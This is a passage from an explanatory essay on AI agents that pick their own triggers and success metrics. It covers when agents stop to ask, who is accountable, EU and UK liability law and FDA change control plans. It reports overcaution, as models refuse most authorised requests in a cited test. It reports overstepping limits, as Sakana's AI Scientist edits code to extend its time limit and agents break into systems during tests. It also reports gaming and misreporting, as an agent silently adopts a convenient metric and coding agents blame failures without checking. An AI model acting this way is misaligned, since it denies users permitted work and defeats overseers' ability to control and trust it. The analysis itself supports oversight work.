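One remedy is to choose skills in a separate step before the work begins. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with 100 irrelevant skills, this raised the share of relevant skills loaded from 53.3% to 73.0%, and the share of tasks solved from 49.4% to 54.9%. The separate step can still leave out a skill that becomes relevant halfway through. A rule like the refund limit is safer in the instructions that the agent always sees, and safer still in the code that pays refunds.

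Agents can also fail after loading the right skill. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents often applied sound guidance mechanically, missed one of its conditions, or carried over assumptions that no longer held.

### When the system writes the triggers

Some systems write their triggers as well as judging when they apply. In *ReSkill* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model studies an agent's recent successes and failures, then writes or revises skills, each with a condition that determines when it loads. The model also updates a list of checks used to diagnose what went wrong. The training process tests the same agent on the same tasks with the old and new sets of skills, and keeps the new set if it appears to lead to more successes.

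On simulated household tasks, a small model trained this way succeeded 89.8% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the same model trained without skills. The system could rewrite its triggers and diagnostic checks, but the simulated environment still determined whether a task had succeeded.

Before testing a new trigger, the system checks how often it would have fired on past attempts, to make sure it would fire often enough. This is reasonable for household tasks, where a skill that rarely loads can't help much, but it would be risky for detecting rare dangers, where a trigger should rarely fire. On the platform in the invented example, a perfect detector would flag 1% of messages, and a rule that required frequent firing would reject it.

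### Work that starts unattended

A trigger can also start work when nobody is watching. Meta's agent can run on a schedule or in response to an event. In an example from Daley and colleagues, a team asks it to flag anything unusual in a morning report. The team sets the time, but the agent partly decides what counts as unusual. If a report flags nothing, the team cannot easily tell whether the experiment is healthy or the agent overlooked something. The agent's compulsory health checks reduce this risk because they run whether or not the agent considers them relevant.

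Event triggers are riskier than daily reports in this respect. If a trigger fails to fire, no report is sent and nobody is expecting one, whereas a missing daily report is at least noticeable.

Agents already do this kind of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its Claude models, and had Claude rate each one for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. Monitoring email and alerting operators to urgent business messages was among the groups of actions with the highest autonomy, averaging 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. The low risk rating makes sense for the alerts themselves, but the ratings cover only actions that agents took. They leave out urgent emails that the agent misjudges, because those emails produce no alert to rate.

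### When should an agent call a person?

An agent that can ask for help needs some condition for when to ask. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that the usual way of scoring agents favors conditions that make them ask too rarely. Suppose a task requires an employee number that the agent does not have. On a typical benchmark, an agent that guesses correctly gets full credit, while one that stops to ask may get none. If asking earns no credit, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average. The paper cites research showing that graders for some web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks the user's credit card. Companies create a similar incentive when they judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how few turns they take.

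If an agent adjusts its own condition for asking in order to complete more tasks, it will tend to ask less. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would instead tie the condition to the action that the agent is about to take. The agent should stop in three situations:

- Required information is missing. A manager writes "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", and the company has two employees called Sarah.
- The agent cannot confirm something it needs to know, such as whether a server it has just restarted is running.
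- The action has serious consequences and nobody has explicitly approved it. People decide in advance which actions these are, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive or let someone talk it into treating a risky step as routine.

They tested this on seven models with 120 hazardous requests, where the agent should stop, and 24 authorised ones, where it should proceed. In the first version, the agents had no policy on when to stop. In the second, the prompt advised them not to guess and to make sure that users wanted sensitive actions. In the third, separate code checked the three conditions before each action. Four of the models show the range of results. Each cell gives the share of hazardous requests stopped, followed by the share of authorised requests carried out.

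| | No policy | Advice in the prompt | Checks in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

The first column only partly supports the argument. All seven models went ahead with many hazardous requests, but their prompt included instructions to proceed efficiently and not to delay. Even with those instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out fewer than a third of the authorised requests. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian treat this as a second form of the same bias, but metrics that reward completion seem unlikely to produce an agent that refuses authorised work.

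Advice in the prompt had unpredictable effects. With it, GPT-4o stopped many more hazardous requests but carried out only one of the 24 authorised ones. The checks in code did better on both counts for most models, but some of the improvement may have come from a sentence in that version's prompt telling agents not to ask again for approval the user had already given. The version with advice alone lacked this sentence. There were also few authorised requests, and many of the scenarios were paraphrases of one another.

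The third check is also a detector, because a separate language model judges whether the user has approved the action. Someone has to decide how strict that model should be, which involves the same trade-off as setting the platform's two thresholds.

### How often do agents stop and ask?

Anthropic has published figures from real use of Claude Code, its coding agent. People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Newer users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving every action to watching the agent and interrupting it.

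On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that its condition for asking is somewhat related to its uncertainty. It is also some evidence against the idea that agents simply learn to continue without asking, although Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, which may counteract any pressure to continue.

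Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to seek approval before an action (11%). People most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The agent probably should have stopped to ask in some of those cases, but the figures don't measure how many.

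Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A larger gap is that these figures cover only the turns in which the agent asked, so, like precision, they leave out the cases where it should have asked but didn't. To estimate those, someone would have to sample turns in which the agent carried on and judge whether it should have stopped. This matters more as users stop approving each step, because they then rely more on the agent's own condition for asking.

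### Cases that no rule foresaw

Fixed rules miss things too, and an agent that can choose what to look for may find them. When someone asked Meta's agent to investigate a strange metric, it discovered in ten minutes that the metric was counted twice on days when the versions of an experiment rotated. None of its skills covered this. The agent wrote its own queries to find when the inconsistency began, and Daley and colleagues estimate that the investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day. A person triggered the investigation, but the agent worked out which condition to test. The obvious next step would be for the agent to make that condition a permanent check.

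Such a check carries much less risk than a raised threshold. People will soon complain about pointless alarms if the agent adds a bad trigger, but they may be pleased to receive fewer alarms if it removes or loosens a good one. It therefore makes sense to let a system add conditions for raising an alarm or calling a person, but to require someone's consent before it weakens existing ones.

Additions still take up reviewers' time. Suppose the platform keeps threshold A and its system proposes an extra rule that would catch 5 of the 10 missed messages but raise 100 more false alarms. The rule is worth having only if a missed harmful message is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and people should judge whether it is.

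## Who is accountable for a measure that the system chose?

When Obermeyer and colleagues found bias in a health-care program, they could raise it with the manufacturer that had chosen the proxy. When an AI system chooses the measure, there may be no comparable person or company to approach. Suppose the hypothetical support agent has adopted "no reply within 72 hours" as its measure of a solved problem without telling anyone, and now solves 550 problems in every 1,000 instead of 700. The company that trained the language model doesn't know about this metric. The firm that built the agent left the choice to the model. The manager who typed "solve customers' problems" believes the score on her screen counts solved problems.

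### Answering, blame and payment

"Accountable" can mean several things. People are *answerable* for an outcome if others can fairly demand that they explain it and expect them to act on it. They are *blameworthy* if they did something wrong, which normally requires that they knew or should have known what might happen and could have acted differently. They are *liable* if the law makes them compensate whoever suffered.

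If a dog that has never bitten anyone slips its lead and bites a passer-by, the owner is expected to explain what happened and in many places has to pay compensation, but may have done nothing wrong. A company can also pay compensation without anyone explaining how the harm happened. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that AI threatens several kinds of responsibility separately, so a remedy for one may not restore the others.

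### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on after it leaves its maker.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can then predict what it will do, even in principle.
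4. It would therefore be unfair to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that the usual ideas of responsibility don't cover some of the harm they do. An agent that picks its own metric fits the argument well, because its builder may be unable to predict even what it will count as success.

Several philosophers reject the last step because somebody decided to use the machine. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices, since people can refuse to accept technology that nobody answers for. Sven Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, compares the people involved to managers and argues that they are mainly responsible because they set the machine's goals, supervise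 it and can stop it. On this view, the people who decided to let the support agent choose its metric must answer for that decision.

That reply seems right about answerability. Whether the same people also deserve blame depends on what they could foresee. They only had to foresee that an agent with a loose goal might choose a measure that rises while the service gets worse, not which measure it would choose. Similarly, a driver who texts at the wheel is to blame for hitting a pedestrian even though he could not predict which one. A builder might have claimed to be surprised in 2004, but that is harder now that developers have published examples of agents changing the terms of their own work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes one from Sakana AI, whose "AI Scientist" was supposed to keep its experiments within a time limit. When experiments ran over, the system tried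 to edit the code to extend the limit.

Even when a bad measure harms people, there may be nobody to blame. Suppose a firm had good evidence that an agent would choose better measures than its manager, and delegated the choice with sensible checks. The firm would have done nothing wrong, but some of the agent's choices would still be bad and some customers would suffer. The same can happen when a careful manager picks a bad measure, though she can usually say why she chose it. An agent will also give a reason when asked, but that reason may not match what determined its choice, as with GPT-6-Luna's "breadth check".

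### Many hands and the nearest operator

Even when a harm is foreseeable, it can be hard to say who should have prevented it. In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials may contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) applies the idea to software. One of its cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing all contributed. Nissenbaum wanted to keep accountability separate from liability, so that paying the victims would not end the search for who had done what.

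Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Operators in a "moral crumple zone" absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology at their expense. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame went to the pilots, who suddenly had to take over and, because of automation, had little practice flying by hand in those conditions.

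Passi and Singh apply Elish's warning to AI agents, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They distinguish delegating an action from delegating *discretion*, the judgement about how to do a task. Older automation mostly took over actions, whereas an agent that receives a goal also decides how to pursue it. Its users may remain formally responsible but no longer see how it makes decisions, which leaves them "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm". Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's assurance to users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control", and object that a pause button doesn't help users who cannot tell when to press it.

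When an AI system has discretion, its choice of measure is especially easy to overlook. If the support agent needs approval for each refund over $500, the manager sees every such refund. But if the agent decides to count a ticket as solved when the customer doesn't reply, the manager gets no approval request, even though the decision affects every later ticket.

### What each party could have prevented

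In the support-agent example, the user is the manager who gave the instruction, and the customers are the people who lose out. The table shows what each party could have known and done.

| | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Models with vague goals sometimes settle on convenient measures | Train the model to ask what counts as success, and publish known failures |
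| Builder of the agent | The agent was free to choose its metric, and chose silence | Fix the metric or limit the options, record every change and show it to the customer firm |
| Deploying firm | Complaints, repeat purchases and refund disputes suggested that problems remained | Compare the score with these outcomes, and give someone the authority to reject a metric |
| User | The reported success rate had risen to 88% | Ask what the rate counted, and report doubts |

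The builder was best placed to know the metric, and the deploying firm had the best evidence of whether it was working. Neither could easily have discovered the problem alone, so preventing it depended mostly on what they told each other.

Small changes to the facts would shift the blame. If the builder's screen displayed only "88% resolved", the builder misled the firm and deserves most of the blame. If the builder used the screen to ask the firm to approve the silence metric, and someone clicked "accept" without checking a single ticket, the firm deserves much more. The manager would deserve some blame if she knew what the rate counted and passed it on as "problems solved". If she objected but had no power to change the metric, blaming her would misplace responsibility in the way Elish describes. The model developer is furthest from the harm, but it would deserve more blame if it knew of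 this failure and advertised the model as safe to leave unattended.

The builder may also have a financial reason not to examine the agent's measure closely. Per 1,000 tickets, the agent's preferred policy solves 150 fewer problems than the better policy and leaves 130 more customers silent. A builder that charged $0.99 for each silent customer would therefore earn about $129 more with the agent's preferred policy.

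Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to settle these matters before anything fails. Builders should let users trace a result back to the steps that produced it and give them practical controls over what the agent may do. Deployers should secure the right to inspect records and commission an independent review, and decide in advance what counts as an incident. Passi and Singh count the use of an unsuitable method as an incident, as well as security breaches, so a bad choice of metric could qualify even if no data leaked and no system broke. Whoever supervises the agent also needs enough time, training and authority to stop it. These recommendations rest on close observation in one laboratory and a wider reading of the research, so applying them to support desks is plausible but untested.

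### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its authority for professional purposes. The builder of the support agent is therefore a provider, and the firm that uses it is a deployer. A firm that builds its own agent is both.

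The model developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, including giving documentation to companies that build on it. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute says that the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026.

Most of the Act's detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or monitor workers' performance. An ordinary support agent is not classed as high-risk, so its provider mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

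For high-risk systems, several of the provider's duties bear directly on the choice of measure:

- The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose.
- The technical documentation must describe what the system is designed to optimise for, and explain why the performance metrics are appropriate.
- The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.
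- The system must keep logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and retain the logs they control for at least six months.

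These rules do not mention a system that picks its own measure. "Prior defined" requires that the metric exist before the test, but not that a person define it. An agent that wrote its own metric the day before the test might satisfy the wording, although the provider would still have to explain why the metric was appropriate. The testing rule governs the provider's tests, but the agent may pursue a different metric once it is in use.

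### When does a change create a new provider?

A deployer or another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a *substantial modification* to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

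A firm could become the provider of a high-risk system by accident if its agent chooses its own metric. Suppose the agent begins to report the silence rate for human colleagues who take over its conversations, and managers use the figures to evaluate those colleagues. The Act lists monitoring workers' performance as a high-risk use, so the firm may have become a provider by adopting it. The law is less clear when an agent in a high-risk system changes its own metric and nobody at the firm does anything. The rule covers companies that "make" a modification, and the Act does not specify whether a deployer makes one by letting the agent run.

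Under the Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed at the outset and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. This rule suits an agent that picks from three approved metrics, since the provider can test each one. It is less clear whether the rule suits an agent that derives a metric from a sentence. The provider could describe the procedure and its limits but not the resulting metric, and the Act does not specify whether describing the procedure is enough. US regulators face the same question with change plans for medical devices.

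No court has had to decide this, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act lets authorities fine companies that break its rules, but even once these duties apply, anyone seeking compensation, including the customers, will have to rely on other law.

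### When an unsafe product causes harm

The EU's main new law on compensation is Directive 2024/2853, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new directive covers products placed on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still applies to older ones.

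Liability under the Directive does not depend on fault. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

A hypothetical smoke alarm adjusts its own sensitivity. Its owners keep pressing the "silence" button when they cook, so it raises the threshold at which it sounds, and one night it misses a fire. No engineer chose that threshold, so under Matthias's argument the manufacturer would seem not to be responsible. Under the Directive, the manufacturer would probably have to pay compensation anyway. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must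 consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Under the recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. For a product meant to prevent damage, like this alarm, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so.

The manufacturer could not avoid liability by proving that the alarm was safe when it left the factory, because that defence is unavailable if the defect comes from software within the *manufacturer's control*. A product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, so most cloud-based agents would remain within their builder's control for as long as they are in use.

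The company could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was in its control. A court would judge this against the most advanced knowledge available, not the company's own. The defence looks difficult because so much published research describes systems that do well on a measure and badly at the task, though a court might ask whether the specific defect could have been discovered. Member states may restrict or remove the defence.

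If the alarm's own learning amounts to a substantial modification, the law treats the modified alarm as a new product from that moment, which normally gives injured people a fresh ten years to claim. But the Directive's general definition excludes changes in performance or purpose that the manufacturer foresaw in its initial risk assessment. A manufacturer that expected the alarm to adjust its threshold would still be liable for a defect, but the original ten years would keep running.

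Claimants don't have to work out which of several companies caused the damage. They can claim the full amount from any liable company, whether it made the product or a defective component, and the companies can then settle how much each of them owes. A contract cannot remove the injured person's rights.

However, claimants may never learn that the system chose its own measure. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the company must compile for the purpose, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect if the product lacks legally required logging. Systems outside the AI Act's high-risk list may not have to keep such logs, so there may be no record of the choice. A claimant can then argue that the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the court agrees, the claimant only has to show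 that the product was probably defective, and the company can try to rebut the resulting presumption.

### Losses that the Directive leaves out

The support agent's typical failures fall largely outside the Directive, which is about whether a product is safe, not whether it works well. The Directive also covers only certain losses suffered by natural persons, so a company cannot claim for its own losses.

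| What follows from the agent's choice of measure | Does this type of loss count? |
|---|---|
| A customer reports a burning smell from a heater, gets a page of links and gives up, and a fire injures her | Yes |
| The fire destroys her furniture | Yes |
| The agent deletes a customer's family photographs, which she cannot recover | Yes |
| It deletes a freelancer's work files | No, because the data were for professional use |
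| A customer never receives a $200 refund | No, because this is a purely economic loss |
| Customers from one ethnic group get less help | No, because discrimination alone does not create liability |

The agent's builder might also argue that the agent was not defective, because the harm came from bad advice and information does not count as a product under the Directive. The injured customer could answer that the defect was in the software, which closed a dangerous case because she had stopped writing.

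Contract, consumer and discrimination law may still help with the excluded losses, but people are unlikely to go to court over small amounts. If the agent's metric costs each of 150 customers $40, the total loss is $6,000, but no single customer has much reason to sue.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, required them to presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. Claimants could also have sought compensation for losses that product liability law excludes, where national law allowed it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

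By October 2026, some members of the European Parliament wanted the withdrawn AI liability rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a debate in which the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer would have to pay, and asked for a law that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. According to Jahangir, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen also said at a summit in Dublin that month that the Act was sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

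Each side's case has a weakness. The AI Act regulates companies but does not compensate victims, so even a full set of rules does not settle who pays. The phone charger is a poor example of what is missing, because the new product rules already cover AI systems that injure people or damage their property. The dispute matters most for economic loss, discrimination, and harm before a product reaches the market. The last category has become more pressing since recent incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

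Reviving the 2022 proposal would help only some of the people harmed by a measure that the system chose. They would still have to show that somebody was at fault, for example by ignoring a duty to monitor the system. If every company had taken reasonable care and the agent still chose badly, there would be no fault on which to base a presumption.

### English law and the missing employee

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers liable without fault, but Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on updating it. The provisional proposals on its *Product liability* page would count software and AI systems as products however the customer receives them, clarify liability for products that someone substantially modifies after supply, and allow courts to presume a defect when proof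 is exceptionally difficult. They would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027.

Other claims depend on contract and negligence. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on how existing English law applies to AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that the Taskforce thinks courts can adapt this law without a new system of liability. The Taskforce also expects companies to keep dividing the risk mainly through contracts.

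Much then depends on bargaining power. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to identify or prevent the harm. If a contract shifts liability this way, the firm running the support desk might have to pay for harm caused by a metric that only the developer could have seen.

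English law also treats an AI agent differently from a human one. If an employee carelessly used silence as the measure of a solved problem and this caused a customer a loss that negligence law compensates, the employer would normally have to pay, even if the employer was not at fault. This is called *vicarious liability*. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that, in the Taskforce's view, the principle does not apply to an AI system's acts because the system is not a legal person. The customer would have to show that a human was negligent, perhaps an employee who deployed the agent without checking its metric. Replacing the employee with an agent could therefore make a negligence claim harder to win, even if the mistake and the loss were the same.

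Causation is a further difficulty. APIL, a group representing injury lawyers, warned in its response to the Taskforce's draft that a court might treat an AI system's learning of new principles as an intervening act. This would break the legal link between a developer's decisions and the harm, leaving a "justice gap" in which nobody has to compensate the victim. The same argument would arise for an agent that derives its own metric. But a court could equally decide that a developer who built an agent to choose its own metric can't treat that choice as an unexpected intervening act.

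Few cases offer guidance. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes how little of this area of law has reached the English courts. A Canadian decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is closer to the support desk example. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision is persuasive on who is responsible for what a chatbot tells customers. However, it depended on a false statement that the customer could produce in evidence, and a customer affected by a hidden metric would have no such evidence.

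### Proposals in the United States

Members of the US Congress have made several liability proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. The most relevant is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news site *Transformer*.

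That approach avoids one difficulty with fault, because a developer could not defend itself by saying that it never intended the action. It fits an agent that breaks into another company's computers better than an agent that closes tickets too early. The customer may count as a third party if she has no contract with the developer, but leaving her problem unsolved is less obviously an action against her. A liability rule aimed at developers might also leave out the builder and the deploying firm, which had much more influence over the metric than the developer did.

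Other proposals overlap with it. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for people outside the contract to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. A duty of care could apply to a builder that let an agent choose its metric without reasonable checks, but courts would have to decide which checks were reasonable.

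Existing law can apply to some delegated decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The court accepted that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent because the employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling concerned delegation from one company to another and did not address who is liable when the software itself selects the criteria.

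## Can overseers approve the measures in advance?

Compensation comes only after harm, and a customer who never learns of a hidden metric will not claim it. Overseers could instead decide which measures count before the system produces any results. Advance approval protects well against the system choosing a measure because its results happen to look good, but much less well against a bad measure. It also assumes that people know what they want before they see what the system does.

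### What pre-specification fixes

To *pre-specify* a measure is to write down what will settle a question before anyone sees the results. Medical researchers do this when they register a drug trial. If the support agent wants to try a new way of answering tickets, the company could record three things:

- the outcome, which is the share of customers who stay silent for 72 hours
- the criterion, which is a rise of at least three percentage points with a p-value below 5%
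- the duration, which is four weeks with every day counted

The agent can still run any other analysis, such as computing 50 other metrics, splitting customers by product or looking into days with unusual results, but the decision to adopt the new policy depends only on what the company wrote down.

Fixing the outcome stops the agent from trying 20 metrics and reporting the best. Fixing the criterion stops it from accepting a p-value of 0.10 when 0.05 is out of reach. Fixing the duration stops it from dropping bad days, as Meta's agent sometimes recommended, or ending the test when the results happen to look good. Suppose an agent tests a change that has no effect, checks the results after each of ten equal batches of customers, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. It will find a "significant" effect about 19% of the time, even though it used a single metric and dropped no data.

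If the company approves several outcomes, it also has to decide in advance how to combine them. A rule that accepts the change if any of three metrics improves brings back much of the risk of trying several metrics and reporting the best. A rule that requires all three to improve will rarely accept a worthless change, but will also reject many changes that help.

None of this makes the metric track the target more closely, so a company that recorded "silence" as its metric in advance could still adopt the policy that solves fewer problems.

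Pre-specification also slows the response to new information. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 tickets a week and discovers halfway through a four-week trial that customers are giving up because its answers are full of links. If the trial policy solves 150 fewer problems per 1,000 tickets, finishing the trial leaves 300 more problems unsolved. A sensible plan therefore also sets a rule in advance for stopping early, such as when complaints double. The next trial can then use new tickets to test whether links make customers give up, with that question specified in advance.

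### How the FDA approves changes before they happen

American medical regulators have a formal procedure for advance approval. Manufacturers usually need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a device. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI, reports that over 1,500 AI devices had FDA authorisation or clearance by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock the models afterwards. A locked model cannot adapt when the patients or the scanners change.

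A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer ask once for permission to make a set of future changes. The FDA introduced the idea in 2019, and Congress later wrote it into law. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, how often it may happen, and whether software or a person will make it.
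2. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria that the changed device must meet.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three parts. Officials explained in a webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional. A manufacturer without one can still apply for each change separately.

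In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a monitor sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires false alarms to drop significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the monitor detects, to stay within a set margin of the original. Without the sensitivity requirement, the manufacturer could meet the false-alarm requirement by raising the alarm threshold and missing more emergencies.

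The condition on sensitivity takes account of uncertainty by requiring the test to rule out a fall larger than the margin. Suppose the margin is two percentage points and a test finds that sensitivity fell by half a point. If the interval around that estimate runs from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 0.5, the new model passes. If a smaller test gives the same estimate with an interval from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 2, the model fails, because sensitivity may have fallen by more than two points.

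When a modification misses its criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the device unchanged. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if a server crashed during the test, but each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Coding agents blamed most of their failing tests on something unrelated, usually without checking, so a plan for an AI agent should let someone other than the agent decide whether a failure counts.

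### What falls outside a plan

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers who summarised the current guidance, note that a plan covers only the changes it specifies, and only if the manufacturer carries them out exactly as described. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains its patient monitor and notices that the new model can predict instability. This could be very useful, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the company needs a new authorisation before it can sell the device for that purpose.

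In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different *reference standard* from the one in the protocol. A reference standard is the best available way of establishing each patient's true condition. The change to the model was on the approved list, but the company still needs a new authorisation because it changed the reference standard. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new authorisation too.

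Manufacturers have used such plans on real products. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a disease that scars the lungs) without an invasive procedure. The FDA had authorised the plan together with the original device. The update had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the developers had to show that the update was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. Keeping the targets fixed made the two versions comparable, which they would not have been if the developers had picked new measures along with the new model.

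However, a plan can include only the changes that the manufacturer foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a similar scheme for Europe, points out that makers of innovative devices often cannot anticipate their changes when they apply. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the EU's AI Act does not specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be.

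A plan as specific as the FDA wants could cover a support agent that picks from approved metrics, but not one that derives its own. The FDA is willing to consider changes that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them, but it defines AI in terms of "human-defined objectives". A medical device's protocol also names a reference standard for each patient's true condition, whereas a company with a support desk has no record of which problems were really solved unless it pays someone to find out.

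### Reward Reports

A change plan sets out what may change, but overseers also need a record of what the system is pursuing now and how that came about. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a form for this record. They argued that existing documents such as model cards, which describe a trained model and its performance, don't record why the designers chose an objective or what evidence would change their minds.

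A Reward Report has six sections, on the system's basic details, its aims, the people it affects, its technical design, its evaluation and its maintenance. Several of the entries are useful for approving a metric:

- *Performance metrics* are those in the system's reward, plus any that designers use to tune it. The report gives the reason for each and where it came from.
- *Oversight metrics* are those that people watch but the system gets no reward for. The report explains why they are not part of the reward.
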